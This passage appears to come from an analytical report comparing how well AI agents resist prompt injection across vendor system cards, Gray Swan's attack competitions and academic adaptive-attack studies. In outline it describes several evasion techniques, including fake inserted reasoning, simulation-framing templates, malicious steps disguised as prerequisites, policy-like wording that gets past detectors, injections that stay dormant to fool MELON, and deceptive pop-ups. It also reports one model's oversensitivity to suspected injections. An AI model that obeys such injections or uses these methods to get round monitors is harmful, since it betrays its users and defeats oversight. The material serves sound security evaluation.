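For Opus 4.8, probes cut the attack success rate by about 70% in coding but by only 28% in computer use. The computer-use result is relevant to browsing agents because many of them also work from screenshots. The test had only 14 computer-use scenarios, so small differences mean little. For example, the number of scenarios in which an attack worked rose from seven to eight with probes on, because one attempt out of 200 succeeded in a scenario where none had without them.

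A model's result on one kind of task is also a poor predictor of its result on another. Mythos 5 was among the hardest models to attack in coding and computer use, but nearly 30% of attacks worked against it in the browser test. Both the tasks and the attackers differed, so it isn't clear which explains the gap.

### A stronger attacker in September

In September, Anthropic published results for a new version of Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on a more diverse set of attacks. The test used the same 40 coding scenarios as before. Against Opus 5 without probes, the attack success rate rose from 2.68% with the previous version to 90.93% with the new one, and at least one attack worked in every scenario.

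| Model | Previous attacker | New attacker | New attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

In July, Opus 5 had looked only slightly weaker than Sonnet 5. Against the new attacker, it was far weaker than Sonnet 5 when neither model had probes, and roughly equal when both did. Probes reduced successful attacks by about 80% on Opus 5 but only 19% on Sonnet 5. Anthropic trains probes on a model's internal representations, so probes that work well for one model may work less well for another.

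Anthropic regards the new attacker as a stress test, not a measure of what real attackers can do, because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it was later tested on. That is a fair reason for caution about the 90.93% figure. But the previous attacker had also trained on those scenarios, and Opus 5 had looked nearly safe against it. The earlier low rate therefore depended on the limits of that attacker.

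The September card also corrects an error in earlier tests. Gray Swan found that runs of the newest models labelled "without thinking" had allowed the models to think. The corrected attack success rate against Opus 5 in computer use without thinking was 3.57%, not the 0.39% reported in July. In the July card, Opus 5 had appeared to resist attacks about equally well with and without thinking.

### Why newer models sometimes do worse

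The Opus line didn't improve steadily. In computer use, VentureBeat reports that single attack attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 with thinking on. The rate fell to 0.46% for Opus 4.7, rose to 7.14% for Opus 4.8 and fell to 0.54% for Opus 5. In the browser test, attacks succeeded five times as often against Mythos 5 as against the older Mythos Preview. Sonnet 5, which Anthropic describes as less capable than its leading models, had the lowest attack success rate in the browser without safeguards in both July and September.

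Developers have to balance resistance to attacks against usefulness. Anthropic acknowledged in May that Opus 4.8 was slightly worse than Opus 4.7 at resisting injections in coding with safeguards on, but said it offered a better trade-off between robustness and false positives. It was less likely to mistake harmless content for an injection and abandon a legitimate task.

Sonnet 5 may have erred the other way, toward too much suspicion. Anthropic lists "oversensitivity to suspected prompt injection" among the complaints from employees who tried the model before release. The card doesn't measure how often this happened, but the complaint suggests that some of the model's resistance may come from being more suspicious of everything. That could be a nuisance when a user asks the agent to follow the printer guide.

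Reasoning before acting doesn't reliably help. Turning thinking on lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test. More reasoning gives a model more chances to detect an out-of-place instruction, but perhaps also more chances to reason its way to following it. The system cards don't test either explanation.

The origin of the attacks may also affect the results. The red-teamers wrote the browser attacks for Opus 4.7, and an attack tends to work best on the model it was written for or on similar models. Anthropic warned in May that the attacks might miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8 or other models. A model that differs more from Opus 4.7 could therefore look safer than it is. This can't fully explain the results, because Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.7.

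By September, a newer model could also do worse because some of its requests went to an older one. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request that may be seeking dangerous help with cybersecurity or biology, the system hands it to an earlier model. Anthropic first included these handovers in its tests that month. In the browser test, 29 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 without probes. Of these, 21 succeeded after a handover, including 20 against Opus 4.8. Only about 16% of attempts involved a handover. These figures imply that attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of attempts with a handover and less than 1% of the rest.

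The handovers distorted the coding test even more. Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the valid responses to requests meant for Opus 5. This probably explains why the previous Shade attacker's success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. A safeguard against one kind of misuse had made users more vulnerable to prompt injection, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

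### What zero successes can show

Anthropic's July result for Opus 5 with auto mode was zero successes in ten attempts at each of 129 environments, or 1,290 attempts. If each attempt independently had a chance *p* of success, the chance of seeing none would be

(1 − *p*)^1290.

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.23%, so by the usual statistical convention the result rules out success rates above 0.23% per attempt, but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

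The calculation sets the upper limit too low because attempts in the same environment aren't independent. Without safeguards, about 48 attacks succeeded against Opus 5, all of them in 11 of the 129 environments. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, we would expect successes in about 40 environments. Repeating an attack where it has already failed evidently adds little information, so it's safer to count environments, which gives the upper limit of about 2.3% mentioned earlier.

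Even the lower limit, a success rate of 0.23%, would allow 23 hijacked agents if 10,000 read a page with a planted instruction. To lower the limit to 0.01% per attempt, a tester would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success.

The difference between zero and one successful attack is also mostly luck at this scale. One attack in 1,290 worked against Opus 4.8 with the newer safeguards. If attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at the same rate, it would have had about a 37% chance of stopping every attack in the test. In September, auto mode stopped every attack on Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but one attack in 1,100 got through on Fable 5, after a handover to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

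The models faced much the same attacks in much the same environments, so adding up their zeros to get a larger sample mainly confirms that auto mode stops those attacks. Both upper limits are also valid only if the environments were drawn at random from the web, which they weren't.

### How far the test favours the attacker

Anthropic's argument that its tests favour the attacker holds for coding and computer use. In the browser test, every environment contains a strong attack that the model is certain to see, whereas most ordinary pages contain none. The rate of successful attacks in this test therefore overstates the risk per page visited.

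Red-teamers had developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7 by May, and Anthropic then ran them against Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer safeguards first appeared in a June card, and none of the cards describes attackers revising the attacks to get past them. Because the attacks weren't optimised against these later models and safeguards, the test works like a static benchmark for them. VentureBeat wrote that the browser attacker "adapted in real time", which fits the search for attacks on Opus 4.7 but not the later test of Opus 4.8.

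Anthropic now describes its tests more carefully. In July, it said that they favour the attacker in browsing, coding and computer use. In September, it said this only of coding and computer use, and no longer called the browser evaluation "adaptive".

The new Shade attacker's results give some idea of what an adaptive browser test might find. Against probes alone, it succeeded in 18.21% of coding attempts on Opus 5, compared with 0.39% for its predecessor. Auto mode also checks the agent's actions, so it might stop more attacks than probes alone. Until someone publishes a browser test of auto mode against a comparable attacker, the zero result is evidence only that these safeguards stop a good set of attacks written for an older model.

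Anthropic designs these tests itself and has a commercial interest in the results, but several details make the results more believable. A program, not an employee, decides whether each browser attack succeeded. The company published a 29.7% rate for one of its strongest models, reported that Opus 4.8 had got worse in places, corrected the thinking error and announced an attacker that beat Opus 5 in every coding scenario. It also replaced its old tests, even though its models were already close to perfect on them.

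Outsiders can't check whether the 129 environments cover the sites and tasks that matter most to users. The low-severity label is also Anthropic's own judgement. The results are good evidence that its newer models and safeguards resist the tested attacks much better than earlier ones did. They are weaker evidence of how well the current product resists attackers who study it.

### What other developers publish

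Other developers give users much less to compare. After the Opus 4.8 card came out, VentureBeat reviewed the published safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that no two companies had measured the same thing.

Google claimed in its Gemini 3 documents that the model was more resistant to prompt injection, but gave no attack success rate. Its report on severe risks from its models includes attack tests, but they don't cover injection. Chrome's layered design may work well, but users can't tell from these documents how often attacks get past it.

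Meta published results for LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards that developers can put around a model. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, its two main components together reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. This result shows how much filtering can help on a fixed public benchmark, but not how well a Meta model resists attacks in a browser.

Perplexity has published the rates at which its filters detect injections. These rates do not measure how often the agent in Comet would obey the injections that the filters miss, so they cannot be used alone to work out how often attacks succeed against the whole product.

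OpenAI reports the share of attacks that its models resist. Its card for GPT-5.5, in April 2026, had one injection test, which used known attacks on connectors, the links through which a model reads a user's other services. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 with thinking, so the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Here too a newer model did worse, although VentureBeat notes that OpenAI didn't present the change as a regression.

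OpenAI has since retired older injection tests as saturated and now uses attacks from GPT-Red. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%. GPT-5.5's score on connectors, though almost the same as Sol's, doesn't show that the two models are equally robust, because it comes from a different test.

In the GPT-Red test, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. But the test mixes browsing with other kinds of agent task, so an Atlas user can't learn from OpenAI's figure how often attacks on web pages succeed. Comparing the 0.21% with Sonnet 5's 0.93% in Anthropic's browser test also doesn't show that Astra is the safer model.

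OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the model had trained against the same kind of attacker that later tested it. Holding back some attacks for the test prevents a model from memorising them, but it doesn't show how the model would do against an attacker that uses different methods. He et al. found this kind of gap in a small model.

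## Public attack competitions and the benchmarks built from them

Training against an automated attacker may leave a model open to methods the attacker never tries. One way to find those methods is to pay large numbers of people to attack the models. Gray Swan, the company behind Shade, does this on a website called the Arena, where security researchers and beginners compete for cash. Gray Swan turns their successful attacks into benchmarks for testing other models.

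### How the competitions work

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held the Agent Red Teaming challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Croft writes in *Agent Red-Teaming* that nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models whose names the organisers had hidden. Sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the prize pool reached $171,800. Gray Swan paid 161 people, some for finding the most successful attacks and others for being first to break a particular model on a particular task. Zou, Lin and colleagues report 1.8 million attacks, more than 60,000 of which succeeded, in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

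In some of these attacks, the attacker was the agent's own user. In one example from Zou and colleagues, a user persuades a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. A browsing agent's user is normally the victim, so the results of this first challenge don't apply directly to browsing.

The next competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, is more relevant to browsing agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its first round, which Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with $40,000 in prizes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The scenarios covered agents that call tools such as email or shopping services (18), coding agents (15), and agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard (8).

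In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant writes the body of a marketing email in the inbox and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The participant can see the whole conversation up to that point and knows exactly which action the assistant must take for the attack to succeed. The assistant then gets one turn, in which it can use its tools several times.

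Participants could see the agent's response and revise an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. After Gray Swan removed exact duplicates, 271,588 attempts remained, of which participants submitted 67,634. The judges accepted 8,648, or 12.8% of submissions and 3.2% of attempts. The published success rates use attempts as the denominator, which includes many early drafts that participants had given up on.

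### What counts as success

To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. In most scenarios, code checked whether the agent had taken the target action. A language model then read the agent's final reply and scored it from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, which always included concealment. The attack had to score above 7 on each. Nine of the 41 scenarios used only one of the two checks.

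Concealment matters because people tend to read an agent's final reply and skip the long record of its actions. The user in the vendor email example might look only at the draft replies.

The requirement also lowers the success rates. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the check on actions about 16% of the time, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's published rate is 0.5%, but only 23.7% of the cases in which it took the harmful action also passed the second check, so it must have taken the action in roughly 2% of attempts. An action such as a bank transfer may harm the user even if the agent mentions it afterwards.

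### Which models fell

Every model in the competition was vulnerable to at least some attacks. Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. The two other Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%.

Even the best model looks much weaker when results are counted by scenario. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35.1%) that Dziemian and colleagues included in this count, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successful attacks accumulated at a fairly steady rate as attempts continued, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas against any of the models.

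Models' general ability did not reliably predict how well they resisted attacks. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found a weak negative correlation (*r* = −0.31) that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on those questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

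The computer-use scenarios are the most relevant to browsing agents. Gray Swan built simple web pages for them, such as a booking system and a content moderation dashboard, and let participants write in places like sidebars and advertisements. Across all models, 3.13% of computer-use attempts succeeded, compared with 4.82% for tool use and 2.51% for coding. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16.2% of computer-use attempts succeeded, nearly double its rate for tool use. Opus 4.5 was also easier to attack in computer use than in tool use, but its computer-use rate was only 1.1%.

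Inserting fake reasoning that the agent might mistake for its own had the highest success rate of any technique, but it worked in only 4.3% of the attempts that used it. GPT-Red learned the same technique in training. Most of the models in the competition had their own reasoning switched off, so the results don't show how well the technique works on models that think before acting.

### How far attacks carried over

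An attacker who doesn't know which agent will read a page needs an attack that works on many of them. To measure how well attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and reran them on every competition model and two others.

The results depended heavily on which model an attack had first beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked against Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time against Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who wants attacks that work on many models would therefore do well to practise on the strongest one available.

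Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with very few changes. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. One participant contributed all 63 versions of it. Dziemian and colleagues interpret such attacks as evidence of a shared weakness in how models follow instructions, and they call for defences in the system around the model, including limits on what an agent can do.

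An attack that had worked once didn't always work again on the same model. Attacks repeated against the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten succeeded at least half of the time. Gray Swan had tested each attack only once during the competition, so some attacks recorded as failures might have succeeded on a second try.

### Turning attacks into a benchmark

The 2,679 attacks also became a benchmark, on which attack success rates ranged from 2.5% against Opus 4.5 to 53% against Qwen3 VL. The rate against Opus 4.5 was five times its rate in the competition, because every attack in the benchmark had already succeeded against at least one model.

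A benchmark built from the successful attacks in a public competition can overstate how robust strong models are. Most of those attacks succeeded against weak models and rarely work on strong ones, so a strong model could score well mainly because the benchmark contains few attacks of the kind that threaten it.

Gray Swan keeps most of the attack texts private. It has published the test software and 95 attacks on Qwen that didn't work against any of the closed models, and it offers to run the full benchmark on request. Participating developers receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, while the UK and US government institutes receive everything. Gray Swan also uses techniques from the Arena to train Shade, the automated attacker in Anthropic's coding tests.

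### Repeated attempts on the earlier benchmark

The 2025 challenge produced a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART). When Zou and colleagues released it, attacks succeeded against nearly 100% of the agents and policies they tested. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 resisted attacks better than its rivals, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, but a single attack still succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Rates for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92%.

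The table compares attack success rates against Opus 4.5 with the rates expected under two assumptions. The third column shows the rates if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success. The last column shows the rates if attempts had about a 7.5% chance in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest.

| Attempts | Reported | Same chance in every scenario | No chance in 37% of scenarios |
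|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The first assumption is close at ten attempts but far off at 100. The second fits all three rates, but other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios would too. Some scenarios evidently resist attacks far better than others, so an attacker who fails at one may do better by moving to another than by trying again. Even a scenario that has withstood a hundred attacks might be vulnerable to a new kind.

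A single scenario can therefore be misleading. In June, Willison (2026) described a public challenge in which some 6,000 attempts failed to break an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had rules against revealing credentials because of anything in an email. He thought that training had made injection much harder, but he still wouldn't use such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage. The failed attempts are good evidence about that assistant and its one secret, but much weaker evidence about an agent that also shops, fills in forms and reads the open web.

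Later Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks in ART. Anthropic reported ART results for Opus 4.8 in May 2026, but said in the Sonnet 5 system card the next month that it would retire the benchmark because the scores no longer distinguished between models.

### The 2026 benchmark

Anthropic replaced ART with a set of indirect injections from a later round of the Arena, held in the first quarter of 2026. In that round's 28 new scenarios, participants tried to make agents take irreversible actions, such as deleting data or sending money. Anthropic removed duplicates and selected 1,130 attacks that worked across many models. This selection should make the set harder for a strong model than a set full of attacks on weak models, but it leaves out attacks that exploit a flaw in only one model.

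The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds, with every model reasoning before it acts. A dash marks a rate that Anthropic doesn't state in its text.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
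| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |

Opus 5 let through less than half as many attacks as Opus 4.8, which was released two months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5. An attacker was more likely to succeed with one attempt against Sol than with 15 against Opus 5.

Sol's weaknesses seem to be concentrated in a few scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, almost twice the reported 20.0%. For Opus 5, the same calculation gives about 3%, not far from the reported 2.0%, but its single-attempt rate is too small and too heavily rounded to be much evidence of whether its weaknesses are concentrated too.

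Differences at the top of the table may also depend on very few scenarios. If the average gives each of the 28 scenarios equal weight, one scenario in which attackers succeed a little over half the time would be enough to produce Opus 5's 2.0%. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could easily be due to one scenario, but the gap between Opus 5 and Sol is too large for that.

Other tests rank some of the same models differently, so someone choosing a model from one test could pick the one that did worst on another. Sonnet 5 resisted more attacks than Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser test but fewer here. OpenAI's own test, which used attacks from GPT-Red, ranks the GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives attack success rates of 2.94% for Luna, 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol.

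On an enlarged set of 1,810 attacks, the attack success rate was reportedly 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Sol hadn't changed since the smaller test, so its higher rate suggests that the larger set is harder or that the testers counted differently. In either case, Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%.

Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the larger set and about one-eighteenth of Sol's in the GPT-Red test. One possible reason is that Astra had trained against attacks like GPT-Red's, whereas people wrote the Arena attacks. The counting method could also explain part of the difference, because allowing several attempts per scenario tends to narrow the ratio between two models.

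Gray Swan has kept running new rounds. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026 and includes Reflection's new open-weight model, Beam, in an Arena comparison. Reflection also had Gray Swan use Shade to attack Beam in 85 recorded tasks from coding and personal assistants, with up to 200 attempts at each. Few attempts succeeded, but repeated attempts could still produce a working attack in most scenarios. Reflection warns against comparing these results closely with those of other models, partly because Shade had trained against Claude.

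### Conditions behind the scores

None of these scores measures a browsing product. The 2026 benchmark covers computer use, which involves much of what a browsing agent does, as well as coding and tool use. But Atlas and Claude for Chrome add their own instructions, confirmations and site restrictions to the model, and any of these could change the result. Participants also saw more of the agent's task than a real attacker would, which raises the success rates. Each attack had only one turn to work, which rules out attacks that build up over several steps.

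Safeguards differed too. For the late 2025 competition, Gray Swan asked developers to switch off filters that some of them apply by default. In the 2026 comparison, Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but reached other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some. Any effect on the ranking would have favored Anthropic's rivals, so this difference can't explain why Claude came first.

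The age of the attacks favours newer models. Participants in the first quarter of 2026 couldn't study Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, which came out later. They did attack Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Anthropic says that model's results aren't directly comparable. Opus 5 and Sol both had this advantage, which makes the comparison between them fairer, but neither score measures how well attackers could do with three weeks to work on the model itself. Attackers had that chance with Opus 4.5 in the late 2025 competition and broke it in a third of the scenarios.

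AI developers are also involved in the competitions. Anthropic proposed the one that Dziemian and colleagues describe and made suggestions about its design, and Meta helped develop the scenarios. Researchers from both companies, OpenAI and the two government institutes helped write the paper. Hidden model names and automatic checks made it hard to favour one company's model during the attacks, and attackers still broke Meta's own SecAlign model.

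Anthropic had more control over the 2026 comparison, because it selected the 1,130 attacks and published its competitors' scores. Developers can also train on the attacks Gray Swan shares with them. If participants then reuse the same techniques in the next round, a model can score well without resisting new ones any better.

Gray Swan's latest contest, the IPI Black challenge, addresses one of these gaps. In this three-week public bug bounty, participants attack production agent harnesses, the software that companies build around their models to run them as agents. Reflection, which is sponsoring it with other developers, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. If some of the harnesses browse the web, the results should be more useful to people who use agents than another score for a model tested without a harness.

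## Academic tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

Gray Swan's organisers left most extra safeguards off, so the competitions don't show how well a defence holds up against someone trying to get around it. Researchers who invent a defence usually test it themselves, often on attacks that others have published. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that such tests make defences look much safer than they are.

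A team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences, ten aimed mainly at prompt injection and two at jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the team tailored its attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

### Search, training and human attackers

In the search attack, a language model wrote variations on earlier injections, eight at a time. A second model rated each one from 1 to 10 based on the target's response, and the search kept a varied set of the best to build on. The attack could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

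The reinforcement learning attack also trained the attacker model on the scores of its attempts, as OpenAI does with its own attackers. The attacker had five attempts per session and received the methodology section of the paper describing the defence. In the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but the organisers didn't tell them whether a defence was in place.

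The table shows how the search attack did on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The fixed attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
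| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed template attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a defence that did nothing would have got a perfect score on that test. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the undefended model, and only spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor lowered that rate much. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting add no protection, which fits the results for three of the four models they tested, but not for GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting.

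Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text is meant to keep the model on its task. The search found attacks that got around this by presenting the malicious step as something the agent had to do before it could finish that task. It also found text that got past the detectors because it read like ordinary company policy, which a detector can't flag without also flagging a lot of harmless text. In these tests the attacker could also see the detector's confidence score, which few real attackers would.

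MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same actions both times, the actions probably came from the planted text. Without a description of MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios against the open model Llama 3.3 70B. With one, it found injections that stayed inactive during the second run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

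Training models on fixed attacks did no better. Meta SecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's own attacks, but searching for new attacks raised it to 96%. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded against StruQ in every case tested. Nasr and colleagues point to experience with image classifiers, where only training against freshly optimised attacks gave meaningful protection. CoDeL and OpenAI's training loop for Atlas both train models this way.

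People did better than the search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try a scenario while the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. Most submissions still failed. Against the GPT-5 models, no more than 2.4% succeeded in any challenge with a published rate. Here too, the success rate per attempt was low even though someone always succeeded.

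Nasr and colleagues didn't test CaMeL or similar systems, because attacks on them were certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The study therefore provides no evidence against rule-based designs such as SPIDES, though the researchers note that such designs suit fewer tasks.

### Why fixed tests overstate security

Developers can study the attacks in a static benchmark or train a defence on them, so a low attack success rate may mean only that the defence recognises those particular texts. A real attacker writes the attack after the defence is in use and can adapt to it.

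Fixed test sets also become outdated. Chen and colleagues dated the injections that a deployed browser agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026, and sorted them by type, goal and position on the page. The agent had encountered 481 combinations of these by the end of 2025. Another 133 appeared over the next nine months, and a benchmark last updated in December 2025 would contain none of them.

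Results from more than one team support the case against static tests. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes another adaptive attack tool, cites a study in which attackers with full access to the model's internals succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the eight agent defences they tried.

Fixed tests have some value because they take few resources to run, anyone can repeat them, and they can show that a defence fails. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that stops only familiar attacks will also stop attackers who copy them. An adaptive test can't prove security either, since a better attacker might get through.

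### Pop-ups that look ordinary

Most of the 12 defences protected agents that called tools and read text. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues at the University of Utah tested defences for agents that look at web pages. They put a pop-up on screenshots of ten real websites, including Booking, Walmart and the BBC. The pop-up might be a notice that the user's session had expired or a request for a quick security check. Its button started a download, or led to a fake sign-in form or a page that asked for a permission. The malicious address was in the page's code but never visible on screen.

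The test combined six pop-ups, three outcomes and ten sites to make 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent. One kind sees only screenshots, and the other also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. Each defence was tested three times on each page, for a total of 540 runs. The adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked but not its internal parameters. It could use feedback from the defence to revise the wording and background over up to ten rounds, counting the original page as one.

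The table gives the share of runs in which the agent requested the file, typed into the sign-in form or granted the permission before any defence intervened.

| Defence | Kind | With page elements, before | After | Screenshots only, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| VPI-Bench warning | Prompt | 89.4% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| Pop-ups warning | Prompt | 91.9% | 94.8% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
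| WASP warning | Prompt | 93.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| Worked examples (ICD) | Prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD, 0.8 billion parameters | Detector | 88.7% | 95.4% | 92.0% | 96.3% |
| WARD, 2 billion parameters | Detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | Detector | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| Image classifier | Detector | 89.3% | 95.6% | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| Text classifier | Detector | 89.3% | 94.3% | – | – |
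| General model asked to detect | Detector | 89.3% | 95.9% | 92.0% | 95.9% |
| DeAction | Action check | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |

After adaptation, attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs on average for both kinds of agent, but most of the defences had already failed against the original pages. The pop-ups in an older benchmark, VPI-Bench, state the malicious task openly. When Zhang and colleagues ran the page-element agent on them, SnapGuard, DeAction and both versions of WARD stopped every attack. Hiding the purpose behind a routine notice defeated WARD without any search.

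SnapGuard was the main exception, though it may have worked for the wrong reason. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity, which plain borders in the screenshots helped trigger. Most of the protection disappeared when the attacker changed the background. DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task, held up best with the agent that reads page elements, because it often refused to grant permissions. With that agent, it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages, against 5 of 60 with the agent that uses screenshots. None of the detectors raised any alarms on harmless pages.

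Zhang and colleagues measured these false alarms, not how many user tasks the agents completed. Because an alarm ended the run, DeAction would have cut short most of those harmless tasks. When the researchers retrained the larger WARD detector on their own attack pages, it stopped all the original attacks, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7% with page elements and to 38.9% with screenshots, apparently because it had learned to flag pop-ups in general.

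The set-up probably raised the attack's success rates. The site behind each pop-up was only a picture and the pop-up had a single button, so the agent had little else to click. The agent was also a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and none of the defences limited which sites it could open. A browser that asks before visiting an unrelated site, as Google designed Chrome to do, might have caught the fake sign-in page without judging the pop-up's wording.

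### BrowseSafe++ and its adaptive attacker

Perplexity's original BrowseSafe benchmark had 14,719 pages for detectors to read as HTML, and the researchers made up the injections. BrowseSafe++ has 38,675 pairs of pages, and 32,187 of the pairs contain injections from real websites. The two pages in a pair differ only in whether the injection is present, so a detector can't score well by learning that attacked pages tend to differ in topic or layout.

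Each page comes in four forms: HTML, Markdown (simplified text), an accessibility tree (the outline of a page that screen readers use) and a screenshot. In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection and the page share no language. The benchmark covers dozens of languages, but about 89% of the injections include English, so overall scores are a weak guide to performance in other languages.

The table gives results for the three text forms. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

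| Detector | F1 | Harmless pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 93.0–98.3 | 1.4–7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.3–91.6 | 13.8–15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.0–89.7 | 19.1–21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.4–89.5 | 21.0–27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.4–86.5 | 3.8–4.8% |

Perplexity trained BrowseSafe-Guard, its own small detector, on other pairs from the same collection, while the general models had only a prompt, so BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage on this test. Half the test pages contain an injection. Injections are much rarer on the open web, so a much larger share of any detector's flags there would be false alarms.

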